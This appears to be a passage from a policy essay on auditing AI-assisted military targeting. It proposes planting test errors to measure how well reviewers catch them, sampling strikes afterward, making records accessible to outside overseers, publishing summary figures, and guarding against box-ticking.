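If real errors are subtler than the planted ones and reviewers catch only 40 percent of them, the 48 they caught imply a total of 120, of which 72 got through. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. Staff should therefore copy past mistakes, such as an old entry with a recent image that seems to fit the label at first glance. They can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

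A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch eight of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 44 and 97 percent. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 percent. A headquarters that reviews 300 files a day and plants one file with an error for every 50 real files would have about 180 results after a month, and this would add roughly 2 percent to the work.

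The danger is that a planted target reaches an artillery unit. The software would have to block any planted file from becoming an order, and an officer who knows which files are planted would have to remove them before approval. Planting only coordinates that no weapon can be assigned to, such as points in open sea, would be safer still, but reviewers would soon recognise them. The staff should stop planting files when a battle leaves no time to spare.

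Planted cases could also supply numbers that existing proposals leave blank. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a NATO research group's draft requirements for each of the six dimensions. One requires a system to give trained people "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system and then act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable. If reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors when given twenty minutes and 20 percent when given two, the project has a reason to require twenty minutes.

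### Errors found after the strike

The number of errors found later depends on how hard anyone looks. An army that cuts its team for assessing civilian harm will find fewer mistakes, so its record will seem to improve. Any published count of errors should therefore come with the share of strikes that somebody re-examined.

Waiting for complaints also skews the count towards places with journalists, relatives and phone reception. A random sample avoids this. If inspectors re-examine 300 randomly chosen strikes and find no misidentified target, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. A 1 percent rate would still mean 135 wrong targets among the 13,500 American strikes reported in Iran. The inspectors would also need evidence from after the strike, such as what burned, who came to the funerals and what people at the business next door say the target was. Much of that is hard to get in enemy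 territory.

These figures are of little use if nothing happens when they get worse. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues for a pause after grave civilian harm, based on the "error budget" in software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. A headquarters could apply the same idea before such harm occurs. For example, if reviewers miss more than a fifth of planted errors in a week, the staff would halve the daily target list until the reviewers' detection rate improves. A commander would have to accept that rule before the campaign, because nobody will want to create it once the campaign is under way.

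### Who can check the records

Records can be used to hold people to account only if someone outside the headquarters can read them and act on what they find. Secrecy hinders each outsider who might do this, though not always in the same way.

Commanders can check the records soonest, and they can shorten the next day's target list. But they are judging their own organisation, often while their superiors press them for more targets. Secrecy can also limit what they can check, since an officer in a coalition may receive a label without its source. GC REAIM adds that commanders need qualified people to explain technical documents in the time available.

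An inspector general works inside a defence ministry but outside the operational chain of command, and can compare records from several headquarters. In the United States, the defence secretary may by law stop an inspector general's inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The records most relevant to a disputed strike are likely to contain such plans or intelligence.

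National audit offices, such as the American Government Accountability Office, work for the legislature and are used to judging whether an organisation follows its own procedures, so they are well suited to checking decision records. An auditor could draw 200 records at random and count how many lack a date for the oldest source, without judging the targets. But the auditor needs the right clearance, and audits often appear years after the events. The AutoPractices Project also recommends independent audits of the systems themselves, and warns governments against over-trusting suppliers' claims or relying solely on test results from allies.

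Legislators can demand answers and withhold money. Those on the right committees may read classified files, but they can't discuss them in public and usually have few staff who can interpret a software log. They also depend on the ministry to hand over the files, and the Minab report shows how long that can take. A law requiring the campaign figures every quarter would spare them having to ask after each disaster.

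Courts differ in whether they will review a military's choice of target. In 2010 an American appeals court refused to decide a claim over the 1998 missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because it regarded the choice of target as a political question, so better records would not have changed the outcome. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not adequately shown why the compound was a military target. Before a court like that, a government could use a full decision record to defend a lawful strike, and without one it might lose even if its commander had good reasons. Governments can still refuse to disclose evidence on security grounds, and some countries let judges see it in closed hearings that the claimants can't attend.

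Coalition partners who supplied intelligence are unusual because they already know the secret information they contributed. Suppose an ally provided the location of the phone near the warehouse and stated that it was accurate only to 150 metres. The decision record would show the ally whether the reviewer received that margin. The ally might not be allowed to see the drone video from another partner, so it could check its own contribution but not the whole identification. It may also hesitate to embarrass a partner or to acknowledge in writing that it helped with an unlawful strike. It has the most leverage before it shares intelligence, when it can make a decision record a condition of sharing, just as the holder of a national veto can refuse to supply aircraft unless a record is kept.

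### What an army could publish

Most of what must stay secret in a decision record concerns where the information came from. An enemy who learned that the army had located a particular phone would throw the phone away. The age of the evidence and the length of the review are much less sensitive, especially in broad bands. A public version of the warehouse record might contain just these lines:

- Oldest source: more than five years old
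- Software ranked the target: yes
- Time for review: under five minutes
- New image before approval: no
- Identification correct: no

This would embarrass the army, but American classification rules forbid officials from keeping information secret to prevent embarrassment. Two more lines would have helped the family of the student killed in al-Qaim, one stating whether the car was the intended target and the other whether software had flagged it.

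An army could publish the number of recommendations in a campaign, the median review time, the number of rejections and the share of strikes it re-examined. It should be more careful about publishing the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, because an enemy who knew that reviewers missed most outdated entries could use empty barracks still listed in the database as decoys. A rounded figure published once a year, after the weaknesses have been fixed, would reveal much less than a weekly one.

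Governments have released both kinds of material before. The US military released more than 1,000 assessments of civilian harm to The New York Times in 2022, according to Airwars. According to GC REAIM, Canada requires government departments to assess the impact of automated systems they buy and publish the results on an open portal, although this applies mainly outside the military.

Outsiders would still have to trust that nobody had rewritten the records. To address this, the army could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them but reveals nothing about the targets. A court or committee that obtains a record years later can compute the code again and compare the two. A match proves that nobody edited the record after the army handed over the code, but not that the record was accurate when it was written.

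### Existing proposals and records

The table compares the warehouse record with records others propose and those allied forces are known to keep. Verdiesen and colleagues designed their oversight framework for autonomous weapons, and Boardman and McNeish extend it to other military AI.

| Proposal or practice | What staff record | What the warehouse record adds |
|---|---|---|
| GC REAIM | Points of human intervention, model settings, training data, software patches, context and outputs | How long the reviewer took and what they opened |
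| The AutoPractices Project | The targeting process, in more detail for riskier systems | A fixed list of fields |
| Verdiesen's framework | Who is accountable for the effects of AI | The evidence behind each decision |
| NATO targeting doctrine | Decisions, advice and target folders | Which software contributed and what it displayed |
| American assessments of civilian harm | Whether a strike harmed civilians | Whether software helped to select the target |
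| Senator Kelly's bill | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions | Informal doubts and a later check of the identification |

Of the proposals, GC REAIM's list gives the most detail about the machine and the least about people. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds would count as a point of human intervention, and the audit trail would look complete. But the commission gives the list as examples, so an army could add review times without departing from it. The commission also argues that model cards, the standard summaries of what an AI model can do and where it fails, are insufficient for military use because they do not address secrecy or enemies who try to deceive the model.

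The AutoPractices toolkit divides human agency into understanding a system, deliberating in time and being able to act. It credits logging only with improving understanding, because logs help users and developers learn how a system behaves. But a log that shows a two-minute review and an unanswered doubt is also evidence about whether anyone deliberated or could act.

Verdiesen's framework is a grid of three layers (governance, the people and organisation, and engineering) and three periods (before, during and after deployment), which is useful for finding missing checks. For the period after deployment, Boardman and McNeish's examples include analysing critical incidents and sharing information with civil society. The engineering examples for that period cover retraining and improving models, so an engineer who followed them might overwrite the model version an investigator needs.

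Allied forces already keep much of this material in separate places. NATO staff have target folders and records of decisions, intelligence agencies keep the dated sources, and the software presumably stores some of its outputs. In the al-Qaim case, nothing seems to have connected the software's work to the file on the strike. Using a single reference number for the recommendation, the target folder, the order to attack and any later assessment of harm would fix this cheaply. The incident reporting programme in the House defence bill would not fix it, because it would leave out the ordinary decisions needed for comparison with the failures.

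### Delay and box-ticking

Officers can reasonably object that paperwork takes time and that delays get people killed. Most of the warehouse record takes no extra time, since the software captures it as people work. Only the written reasons add work. If they take 90 seconds per target, a staff that handles 300 targets a day needs seven and a half more hours, or about one additional person. That is a small burden when the target is a warehouse that will still be there next week. The crew of a ship under missile attack can't write anything, so an audio recording and a short debriefing afterwards would have to do. The AutoPractices toolkit would similarly match the amount of documentation to the risk of the system.

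A complete log would be valuable to enemy hackers because it would show them how the army identifies targets, so the army has to encrypt it and store the most sensitive sources separately. Officers may also record their doubts less candidly if a prosecutor might read them. Aviation deals with this problem by separating safety reports from discipline. An army can promise not to penalize anyone for raising a doubt, though it can't promise immunity for war crimes.

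The more serious objection is box-ticking, which the toolkit partly concedes. It warns that staff may merely work through a checklist of legal and ethical requirements that the organisation has "instrumentalised in support of delivery". Language models make this easier. If a model drafts the reasons for each strike, the fluent paragraph in each record will not show that anyone thought about the target.

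Better questions help to some extent. A reviewer can easily answer yes to "Is the intelligence current?" but would find it hard to answer "What is the oldest source, and what could have changed since?" without opening the file. An inspector can also pick a few records each week and ask the reviewers, within a day or two, why they decided as they did. Staff can test the boxes directly by planting a file with no image attached and counting how many reviewers tick "image checked".
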